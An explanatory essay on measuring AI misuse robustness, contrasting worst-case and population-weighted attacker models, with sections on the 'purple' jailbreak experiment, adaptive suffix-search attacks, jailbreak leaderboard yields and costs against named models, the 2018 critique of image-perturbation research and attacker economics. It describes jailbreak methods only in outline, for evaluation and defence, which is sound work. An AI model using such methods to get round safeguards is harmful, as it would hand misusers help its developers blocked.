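# Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers in measuring AI misuse robustness

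## What misuse robustness is, and two ways to choose the attacker

Misuse robustness is how well an AI system prevents people from using it to cause harm when they try to get past its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or slows misuse, such as training a model to refuse, running a classifier over requests and answers, monitoring, or banning accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards prevent people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types working as new attacks appear.

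In misuse, the harmful goal comes from the user, and the system may be doing exactly what the user wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the central question as how much the assistance changes what that particular person can accomplish, which depends on their expertise, the task, the model's reliability and the available tools. The same answer to the same request may therefore make one person more dangerous but not another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act to mean that a robust high-risk system keeps operating as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards.

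Attackers usually get past a safeguard with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its restrictions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", its term for attacks that circumvent the limits an owner has set on a system's use. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, while a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project would take.

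### A forbidden word

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, built a test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions likely to prompt the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three small language models to avoid it. All three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. For example, one model's answer to the question about red and blue described a colour intermediate between the two.

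The researchers then attacked the trained models with a search program that added a string of characters to the question and adjusted the string until the answer began with "Purple". With such a string attached, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers next trained the models on ten of these strings, and the models perfectly resisted ten new ones found by searching against the earlier version. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, two of the three avoided the word 8.7% and 0% of the time. Rerunning the search was an adaptive attack, which is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

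These models are long obsolete, but they illustrate a problem that still exists. The attack success rate, the share of test attempts that obtain the forbidden output, was zero for people asking ordinary questions and above 90% for someone running the search. Whether the claim "This model does not say purple" is true therefore depends on who is asking.

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In the purple test, the attacker wants the model to output one word, knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and may submit any text.

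A threat model should also specify how many times the attacker can try, which published success rates often don't show. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if at least one qualified, while the other drew only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also gave harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model that had looked like one of the safest in an earlier study. With fifty tries per request and more random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

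### The two definitions in symbols

Let $A$ be the set of attackers that a threat model allows. For each attacker $a$, let $p(a)$ be the chance that one attempt obtains the forbidden output, and let $n(a)$ be the number of attempts $a$ makes in a month. An attempt could be, for example, a single message or an afternoon of trying, but the definition has to stay the same throughout.

Worst-case vulnerability is the highest success that any allowed attacker reaches:

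$$V_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in A} \; p(a)$$

This figure is set by the maximal adversary, an assumed attacker with the greatest skill, knowledge and resources the threat model allows. The figure stays the same regardless of how often such an attacker tries or whether one exists.

Population vulnerability averages success over the attacker population, the people who do try to misuse the system, and weights each by how often they try:

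$$V_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\sum_{a} n(a)\,p(a)}{\sum_{a} n(a)}$$

Low values mean a robust system in both cases. Suppose three invented attackers want the word "purple" from a chatbot whose developer forbids it.

| Attacker | Attempts per month | Success per attempt | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user who asks outright | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Copier who pastes prompts from a forum | 950 | 10% | 95 |
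| Specialist who designs attacks on this chatbot | 50 | 90% | 45 |

For the same chatbot in the same month, worst-case vulnerability is 0.90, which looks very bad, while population vulnerability looks fairly good at 0.023 (230 successes in 10,000 attempts).

If the specialist posts a working prompt on the forum, the copier also succeeds nine times in ten. Total successes rise to 990 and population vulnerability to 0.099, more than four times its earlier value, while worst-case vulnerability stays at 0.90. This happens without any change by the developer or any new attackers, so a population figure holds only while other attackers can't copy what specialists know. Population vulnerability also ignores how much damage each success does. One of the specialist's 45 successes might matter more than all the others combined, which is why expected harm also weights each success by its damage.

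An average can't exceed its largest term, so $V_{\text{pop}} \le V_{\text{worst}}$ whenever the threat model covers everyone who tries. A developer who could establish a low worst-case figure would therefore know that the population figure was low too, without having to study the population. But a low worst-case figure is hard to establish. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that attacks supply only a lower bound on the worst case, because a successful attack proves the system is at least that weak, but a failed one doesn't rule out a better attack. An upper bound requires a mathematical certificate, and most methods for producing certificates do not scale to large systems. Success rates across a population are easier to sample, but measuring population vulnerability also requires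 finding out who the attackers are and how often they try.

Most published work mixes averaging and maximising. The standard formula that Carlini and colleagues give takes the largest error an attacker can cause on each ordinary input, then averages over inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with a probability distribution over harmful requests, a success criterion, and the attacker's resources and information. Measuring population vulnerability also requires a distribution over people.

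### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Machine learning researchers developed the habit of assuming a worst-case attacker while studying image classifiers, where they needed a rule for what the attacker may do. The common rule is the norm-bounded perturbation, a change to an input whose mathematical size stays within a fixed limit. If $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ a measure of distance, the attacker may use any $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Under one popular measure, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, so if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, a pixel at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a change that small, so a classifier that then answers "dog" has plainly made a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues add that such limits keep the test meaningful, since an attacker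 with no limits can typically get past any defence. Carlini and colleagues concede that the rule matches real threats poorly but value its precision. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most defences built around it address no specific security concern. Language models have no equivalent rule. An attacker may type anything and is limited only by practical constraints such as time, skill, money and the number of tries.

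The assumption about what the attacker knows is much older. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and the designer should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle is practical because an army can change a key overnight after a leak but can't easily replace every cipher machine it has issued. Designers may still keep a design secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on that.

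Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They say an evaluator should assume that the attacker fully understands the defence. Anything a developer keeps secret should be easy to replace, and the developer should be sure that nobody can extract it by querying the system. The purple experiment shows why evaluators should assume an informed attacker. One defence paraphrased every question before it reached the model, which scrambled the attack strings and stopped nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues broke it just by taking the paraphraser into account.

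Kerckhoffs's principle is about what attackers know, though people sometimes stretch it into a claim about attackers in general. Someone who knows a system's design may still lack the skill, patience or desire to exploit it. NIST distinguishes knowledge from these other traits reasonably well. It says the main reason to analyse attacks with full knowledge of a system is to test the system against worst-case adversaries. It calls attacks with little or no such knowledge the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

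### Existence, access and consequence

People who announce that someone has "broken" a model tend to conflate three questions: whether a bypass exists, who can find it, and what harm follows.

One successful attack is enough to show that a system's safeguards can be beaten. Red teams, people paid or invited to attack a system so that its developer can measure and fix its weaknesses, often aim to find one, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that such work can serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything. Attackers have tended to succeed against the strongest models. Davies, whose team had by then tested safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, reported a 100% jailbreak success rate across frontier models and said in the same talk that attacks had become significantly harder.

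A model can become much harder to misuse, in the time, skill or money needed to get past its safeguards, even though a successful attack still exists. In the purple test, 100 steps of search found a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) that broke one untrained model. After both rounds of training, the same model could still be broken, but it took a string of 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, gives the clearest recent figures on access. It tested jailbreaks built from 67 components, most adapted from public sources, on leading models in July 2026. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, combining components at random produced 63 universal jailbreaks from 1,000 candidates,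 at an average cost of about $58 each. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231, and random search cost about $278 per jailbreak. For both models, the yield depended heavily on who combined the components.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about what attackers can do with public techniques, but much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, the kind that broke the purple models.

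Consequence is also a separate matter. A forbidden answer does no harm until someone acts on it, and acting has an execution cost, which is the time, skill, money and equipment needed to carry out the harm once the model has answered. The person might also have managed without help, so the relevant measure is uplift, the harm the system adds beyond what the same people could do without it. Success rates can be high even when there is no uplift. Among 160 "harmful" requests in one well-known test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the set's ten requests on political activity. The purple test is the extreme case. A bypass exists, and finding it takes access to the model's parameters and some programming, but it only gets the model to produce a colour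 word.

### What each definition is for

Measuring worst-case vulnerability helps find failures that random sampling would miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversary who is looking for it may find it quickly. Worst-case vulnerability is also the natural measure for a developer who wants to know whether a new defence works at all, or who can't predict who will attack. It doesn't measure how often anyone will exploit the weakness.

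Population vulnerability is for estimating how many attempts to misuse a system in use will succeed, for example in the next month, and whether a change to the safeguards would reduce that number or only inconvenience people who would have failed anyway. The estimate depends on knowing the attackers, and it can miss a rare, capable attacker if the data contain no one like them.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose should shape the test. They would test a spam filter against real spammers, who can't inspect the model, quite differently from how they would test the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind next to each safeguard requirement. For the invented chatbot, that would mean reporting that a specialist who studies it succeeds nine times in ten, and that about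 one in 43 attempts got through in last month's traffic.

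## Justifying the assumed attacker: the 2018 critique of image perturbation research

Researchers first studied norm-bounded perturbations as a curious property of neural networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a very accurate classifier mislabel it. Within five years, dozens of papers had proposed defences against such changes, and many gave security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues asked who the attacker in these papers was supposed to be.

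The 2018 critique found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a random picture from the data, alters it within the norm limit, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. The critique looked for a real product or service whose attackers work under those rules and found none. It covers only work that claims a security benefit. It exempts studies of small perturbations that have other purposes, and older research on spam and malware, where the attackers plainly exist.

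### What a threat model has to settle

Gilmer and colleagues begin with the attacker's goal. Some attackers need a particular mistake, such as a face scanner identifying them as a specific employee. Others, such as spammers trying to get past a filter, can use any mistake that lets their messages through. If an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labelling error, then research on causing and preventing those errors probably misses what matters about the system's security.

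A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. At one extreme, the attacker has access to the model's internals and training data. At the other, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels, perhaps a limited number of times. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to assume full knowledge, but Gilmer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier security research that assuming the attacker has an unrealistic amount of information makes the analysis too pessimistic.

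Many of the papers also left the order of play unclear. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. If the defender goes first, the defence has to withstand every method attackers invent later, which is much harder. Most of the retrained purple models couldn't withstand a new search for attacks. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep changing their methods. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented some of the field's embarrassments, such as the methods for detecting altered images that other researchers broke by adapting to them.

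Most of the critique addresses the remaining question of what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues call this the action space and distinguish five types.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
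| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem genuine to a person | A disguise that has to pass both a face scanner and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

When a broadcaster sells access to a boxing match, an attacker may want to stream it for free on a platform that uses a statistical model to detect copies. The attacker has to show the same match but can alter the video in any other way. Cropping the picture, adding a large background and filming a television screen all work. Viewers will notice the changes but won't mind, because they want the attack to succeed. Pirates already use these methods, and a defence against invisible changes would not stop them.

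The search found no case where an attacker needs the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, since it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different picture. Norm limits are also a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

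### The stop sign and its relatives

Researchers often justified work on perturbations with the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could also put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and fools the classifier every time.

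Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. The designers of a self-driving car therefore have to make it safe when it sees no sign, whether or not anyone attacks it. Once they have, a classifier that gives up some accuracy on unaltered signs to resist invisible changes doesn't look like an improvement.

Other attack scenarios in the literature have similar problems. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray that is meant to overexpose any photograph of the number plate, and it would work even where people review the pictures. A forger who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque still has to get past the bank teller who later examines the transaction. An intruder at a guarded checkpoint would choose a good prosthetic disguise over patterned glasses that fool only the scanner.

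All of these arguments depend on attackers choosing the easiest method that works. That is a reasonable prediction, but it was made without data on attackers, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their own scenarios as sketches. They also accept that researchers should prepare for threats that don't exist yet. They ask only that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security offer at least one convincing case where those rules apply.

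### The test set attack

Researchers measure a classifier's ordinary error on a test set, a collection of pictures kept out of training. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures like these and hopes for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each misclassified some unaltered pictures.

Many defences also made the attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered pictures. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers in which this happened. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures, an attacker needs about 20 tries on average to find a mistake. A defence that raises the error rate to 9% cuts this to about 11 tries. Such a defence may stop invisible changes very well and still help an attacker who uses only unaltered pictures.

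People do use this attack. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures from Twitter users who had fooled a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The successful pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. None of these appeared to require expertise. The attack suits people who don't care which input gets through, such as a troll who wants to post any one of a folder of offensive images. It is much less useful to the person pirating a boxing match, who needs to show that particular match.

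### A leading defence outside its own rules

Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best defence at the time, by Madry and colleagues, used adversarial training, in which the network is trained on pictures altered by an attack. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

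For the new test, Gilmer and colleagues imagined someone trying to post intimate pictures of a victim on social media, past a detector for prohibited content. This attacker needs the victim to stay recognisable but has no reason to keep the changes small. With digits, the equivalent is that a person can still read the original number. Gilmer and colleagues therefore left every pixel within a distance of two from a bright stroke unchanged and altered the background freely. The defended network classified 0% of these pictures correctly.

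Another attack was to draw a line across the picture at a random angle. This needed no information about the network or its training data, and it took a median of 6 queries to cause a mistake. Raising the defence's limit wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit wide enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits.

Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, because they think an attack has to stay within the threat model that the defence's designers stated, and Madry and colleagues made no claims about repainted backgrounds. Carlini and colleagues do consider such results useful, because they can show that a defence has little practical value. The MNIST exercise is good evidence for that narrower conclusion, at least on digits.

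Six queries may also be too many for some attackers. A social media site might ban an account at its first prohibited upload, so the person drawing random lines would need a supply of new accounts. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to argue that a weak classifier can be good enough inside a well-designed system. To test the classifier itself, they suggest devising several families of content-preserving changes, training on only some of them, and measuring how well the network performs on the rest.

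### How often attackers must be present

A defence that adds errors on ordinary pictures may still be worthwhile if attacks are frequent enough. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed such a defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It trains a network on each picture together with an attacked copy and pushes the network to score the two alike. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, against 1.5% for the previous best method, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 72%. According to a chart of theirs, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the defence beats an undefended network only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the kind of attack in the test.

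The rule behind such a figure is short. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers (a different quantity from the success rates $p(a)$ used earlier). Let $c$ be the undefended network's error on ordinary inputs and $a$ its error on attacked ones. The defence adds $\Delta c$ to the ordinary error and removes $\Delta a$ from the error under attack. The total error rates are then

$$E_{\text{undefended}} = (1-p)\,c + p\,a$$

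$$E_{\text{defended}} = (1-p)(c + \Delta c) + p\,(a - \Delta a)$$

The defence pays when the second total is lower than the first, which happens when $p\,\Delta a > (1-p)\,\Delta c$. The two sides are equal at

$$p = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta a}$$

If a defence adds 4 percentage points of error on ordinary pictures and removes 50 points under attack, it breaks even when 4/54, or 7.4%, of pictures come from attackers. If 5% of 10,000 pictures come from attackers, the defence causes 380 extra mistakes on the 9,500 ordinary pictures and prevents 250 on the other 500, so the owner is worse off. At 10%, it causes 360 extra mistakes and prevents 500. A break-even share of 7.1% means that the defence removes about 13 points of error under attack for each point of ordinary error it adds.

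This calculation gives every mistake the same weight, which is rarely right. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email costs more than letting a piece of spam through. If a mistake under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the rule becomes

$$p = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + k\,\Delta a}$$

With the same 4 and 50 points, the break-even falls to 0.8% when $k$ is 10 and rises to 44% when $k$ is one tenth. The relative severity of the two mistakes can therefore matter far more than a few points of accuracy.

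The share $p$ must also count only attackers who use the method the defence stops. Suppose attackers send 10% of the inputs, but half of those inputs are ordinary pictures. The effective share is then 5%, below the example's 7.4% threshold, so the defence makes things worse.

### What stronger attacks did to the figure

In July 2018, the same month as the critique, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) overturned the 7.1% figure in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* by attacking the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The attack improves an altered picture step by step, and the released test code stopped after 20 steps. Raising the limit to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the time the network gave the specific wrong label the attackers had picked. An undefended network also scored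 roughly 0% at that size of change.

So $\Delta a$ was close to zero, and the break-even approaches $\Delta c / (\Delta c + 0)$, or 100%. No realistic share of attackers would justify the defence. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, raised another reservation, which was that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a single network trained on clean pictures, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on an equal mix of clean and attacked ones. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks on that mix and attacked them with increasing effort. The break-even against an undefended network can be recalculated from their accuracy figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour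 photographs.

| Data and attack | Ordinary error added | Error removed under attack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps, one start | 12.6 points | 21.8 points | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps, 100 random starts | 12.6 points | 10.5 points | 55% |
| MNIST, 40 steps, one start | 0.9 points | 97.2 points | 0.9% |
| MNIST, 200 steps, 10,000 random starts | 0.9 points | 89.9 points | 1.0% |

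On the colour photographs, the defence is worth having only if more than half of all inputs are attacks, which is hard to imagine for any real service. On the digits, it is worth having if one input in a hundred is an attack, and a stronger attack hardly changes this. But that 1% includes only attacks that stay within the pixel limit. The exercise by Gilmer and colleagues suggests that a closely related defence removes no error when the attacker repaints the background.

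The break-even is meant to weight attacks by how often they really occur, but it will be badly wrong if the researcher measures $\Delta a$ with a weak attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the general point that a test with any fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the attack would find failures that exist. Anyone running the attack can raise the number of steps, so there was no reason to expect real attackers to stop at 20. Modeling realistic attackers still requires knowing what they could do with a little more effort.

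### Goodfellow's dissent and the case for the worst case

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the logit pairing paper and the critique, disagreed with his co-authors in a signed passage of the critique. They had reasoned that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack, so extra error on the test set should count as a loss of security. Goodfellow replied that volume is mostly irrelevant. One well-known attack calculates a single altered copy of each picture. Those copies occupy no volume among the possible pictures, yet most undefended networks get them wrong, and the attacker knows exactly where to find them. For security, he cared more about whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably, and are shared by different models.

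Goodfellow wanted researchers to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up by approximating the conditions in which people will use the model. He thought it too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. That is an argument for estimating $p$, so on this point he is closer to the population view than "dissent" might suggest. He also defended small perturbations as basic research that might help security later. His point about volume seems right in that a calculated attack needs one try where the test set attack might need twenty. But the stop sign objection remains, because nobody has a reason to do the calculation.

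Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which gives three reasons for studying attacks. One is to defend a system against people who will attack it. Another is to find rare failures, where the "attacker" is a search tool and needs no motive. The third is to learn how machine vision works, since machines come close to human accuracy on many tasks, but small changes that can reduce a machine's accuracy to chance leave people largely unaffected. The last two reasons apply whether or not a real attacker exists.

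Carlini and colleagues defend the norm limit as a minimum requirement. A system that fails the test would almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, because they have more freedom and can also make small changes. This makes the test a reasonable way to reject bad defences. Passing it doesn't show that a system would resist realistic attackers, and the MNIST defence passed but still failed against changes outside the limit. However, a defence that can be broken may still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy malware detectors they assume a motivated attacker can fool, because the detectors still catch unsophisticated attackers who use known malware.

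The two papers are closer on several points than their reputations suggest. Carlini and colleagues say that a threat model with a security purpose should realistically describe some adversary. They concede that a real attacker may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. They also make the break-even argument in words, saying that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm.

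They disagree about how much effort to assume the attacker will make. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume, whatever their purpose, an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack, and they see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. Gilmer and colleagues worry that this leads researchers to neglect simple attacks that are much more likely. Their favourite example is a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to cope with deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time. Years later nobody had a perfect spam filter, but the work had dealt with a real problem. The infinitely thorough adversary is the right assumption for a claim that nothing gets through, but it seems unnecessary for a claim that less spam will get through next month.

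### Language models and the missing limit

Image researchers needed to limit how much an attacker could change a picture because the correct label depends on the picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that judging whether a jailbreak succeeded doesn't depend on the input in this way. If a developer forbids instructions for building explosives, any input that produces them counts as a successful attack. Language models therefore belong in the last row of the taxonomy, where the attacker's input is unconstrained.

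The complaint that researchers restrict the attacker unrealistically does not apply to misuse research, which hardly restricts the attacker at all. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it, which would have made the image problem trivial. The difficulty now is deciding what should count as a successful attack. For example, a user can ask a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied, and the model's compliance reveals no new weakness. A real misuser needs output that is correct and helps with whatever that person is trying to do.

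The worst case has also become harder to calculate. With pictures, a program can work out which direction to change each pixel, and such programs consistently found stronger attacks than people did. Text comes in separate words, so there is no small step to take, and programs tend to produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues reported that human experts were still finding the strongest attacks, using invented personas, long conversations and the tricks of confidence artists. The maximal adversary for an image classifier was a piece of mathematics. For a language model in 2025 it was whichever experts the evaluator could hire, which means that even a "worst-case" test depended on assumptions about people's skill. (Attacks designed around a particular defence make this harder still.)

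Rando and colleagues regret the loss of a simple problem that everyone could measure. One of them is Nicholas Carlini, who had defended the norm limit for its precision six years earlier. They see two good reasons for research, exposing real security weaknesses and advancing scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state which one each paper serves. Demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018.

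They also consider the argument that security has improved because newer models are harder to attack. They accept that developers may have reduced average-case vulnerability, but say that worst-case security has barely improved and that rare successes matter more as models become more capable. A later version, *Position* (2025), has the blunter subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". That verdict is fair only if progress is measured by the worst case. A developer whose safeguards defeat nine in ten copied prompts has changed what most would-be misusers can get, even if an expert still succeeds.

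The break-even rule also applies to language models, where the ordinary error is refusing a legitimate request. Consider the crudest defence, a model that refuses everything. Compared with a model that answers everything, its error rate is 100 points higher on legitimate requests and 100 points lower on attacks, so with equal weights it is the better choice once more than half of all requests are attacks. If one harmful answer is treated as 10,000 times as bad as one needless refusal, the break-even drops to 0.01%, and refusing everything looks sensible for almost any service with a few attackers. This result is absurd for a general chatbot because harmful requests vary so much in severity. A dangerous answer about a pathogen might deserve a weight of 10,000 or far more, but an insulting joke doesn't, and using one weight for all harmful answers ignores that difference.

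*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, applied the 2018 critique to research on jailbreaks. According to the abstract, studying worst-case attackers who use advanced optimisation has its place, but it takes up a disproportionate share of the literature, and few researchers check whether the jailbreaks they find bear on real safety problems. People can write jailbreaks by hand far more easily than they can alter pixels by hand. The talk singles out attackers who work through a conversation over several messages as very common and mostly ignored. Checking how common they are would require records of real use.

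The talk also questions what the success rates measure. Developers have moved away from models that refuse in a judgmental tone, so a current model may respond to a sensitive question with a harmless discussion instead of refusing. Rando and colleagues found that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. Such a test makes a model that has become more polite appear less safe, even though attackers have gained nothing.

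Current threat models still tend to describe an attacker's access in more detail than the attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, defines an attacker who wants harmful output from as many prompts and models as possible with as little effort as possible. This attacker either sees only the model's responses or has full access to its internals. That definition answers the 2018 critique's questions about goals and knowledge, but it fits a bored student as well as a funded criminal group, and it gives no way to estimate $p$.

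## Predicting which possible attacks will be used

Researchers can estimate how often people will attempt an attack by working out what it costs them and what it earns. Security economists were doing this long before language models, to explain why most ordinary internet users come to no harm in a given year even though most of them ignore most security precautions.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley traces the puzzle to the traditional threat model, in which one attacker tries every attack he has against one user until something works. Against such an attacker, blocking all attacks but one is no better than blocking none. But there are too few attackers for every user to face one like this. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered 1,000 to one.

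### A mass attacker faces everyone's defences

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains the gap between possible and actual harm by distinguishing two kinds of defence. A weakest-link defence is only as good as its worst part, while a sum-of-effort defence depends on everyone's combined precautions. Someone who attacks a million people at once faces the second kind, because failed attempts on careful users still cost money, which the attacker has to recover from the careless ones.

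Suppose an attacker goes after $N$ users. Let $s_i$ be the chance that the attack works on user $i$, $g_i$ the money it then brings in, and $C(N)$ the cost of the whole campaign. The attack is worth running only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,g_i \;-\; C(N) > 0$$

Herley argues that the attacker's cost must include finding victims and turning access into cash. A weakest-link analysis covers only the user with the highest $s_i$, who may be very easy to rob.

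Florêncio and Herley give the example of an attacker who guesses bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. As a made-up example, suppose 1% of a million users have their dog's name as their bank password, and the attacker gets $500 from one in ten of those accounts. The attacker would take $500,000 in total from 1,000 accounts.

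| Situation | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dog's name costs $1 to find | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | −$500,000 |
| Each name costs 25 cents | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Each name costs 25 cents, and half the vulnerable users change their passwords | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |

In the first row, a thousand people would each lose $500 to an attack that costs $1 per person, yet nobody attacks them. An attacker who knew who they were would make a large profit. In the third row, the 5,000 users who changed their passwords also protect the 5,000 who didn't, because the campaign is no longer profitable. Neither effect protects a user from an acquaintance who already knows the dog's name.

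### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley divides attacks for money by how their cost grows with the number of users attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam, phishing emails or viruses, doubling the number of users $N$ adds very little to the cost $C(N)$, so $C(2N)$ is much less than $2\,C(N)$. In a non-scalable or targeted attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of users because each one takes some work, such as researching a victim's school to answer a security question. Most kinds of attack are non-scalable, though most of the attacks people see are scalable.

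Scalable attacks are conspicuous, because an attacker can hardly reach millions of people without alerting defenders and rivals who will copy the method. Targeted attackers can avoid notice, but they reach far fewer people and have to make more from each. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that these attackers need victims whose value is unusually high and visible to outsiders, and that they ignore nearly everyone else.

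Such victims are hard to find. Let $d$ be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and let $T$ be the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When $d$ is small, any sign the attacker uses to pick victims must be about $T/d$ times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack and one attack in 20 must succeed, so the ratio is 0.05/0.0001, or 500.

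A population of a million then contains 100 profitable targets. If half of them show the sign, and so does one in a thousand of the rest, the attacker selects about 1,050 people, of whom close to one in 20 are good targets, and misses the other 50 good targets. Such a sign is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Herley cites figures for mammograms that work out to a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of examples. The attacker has to find many victims before learning which signs identify them.

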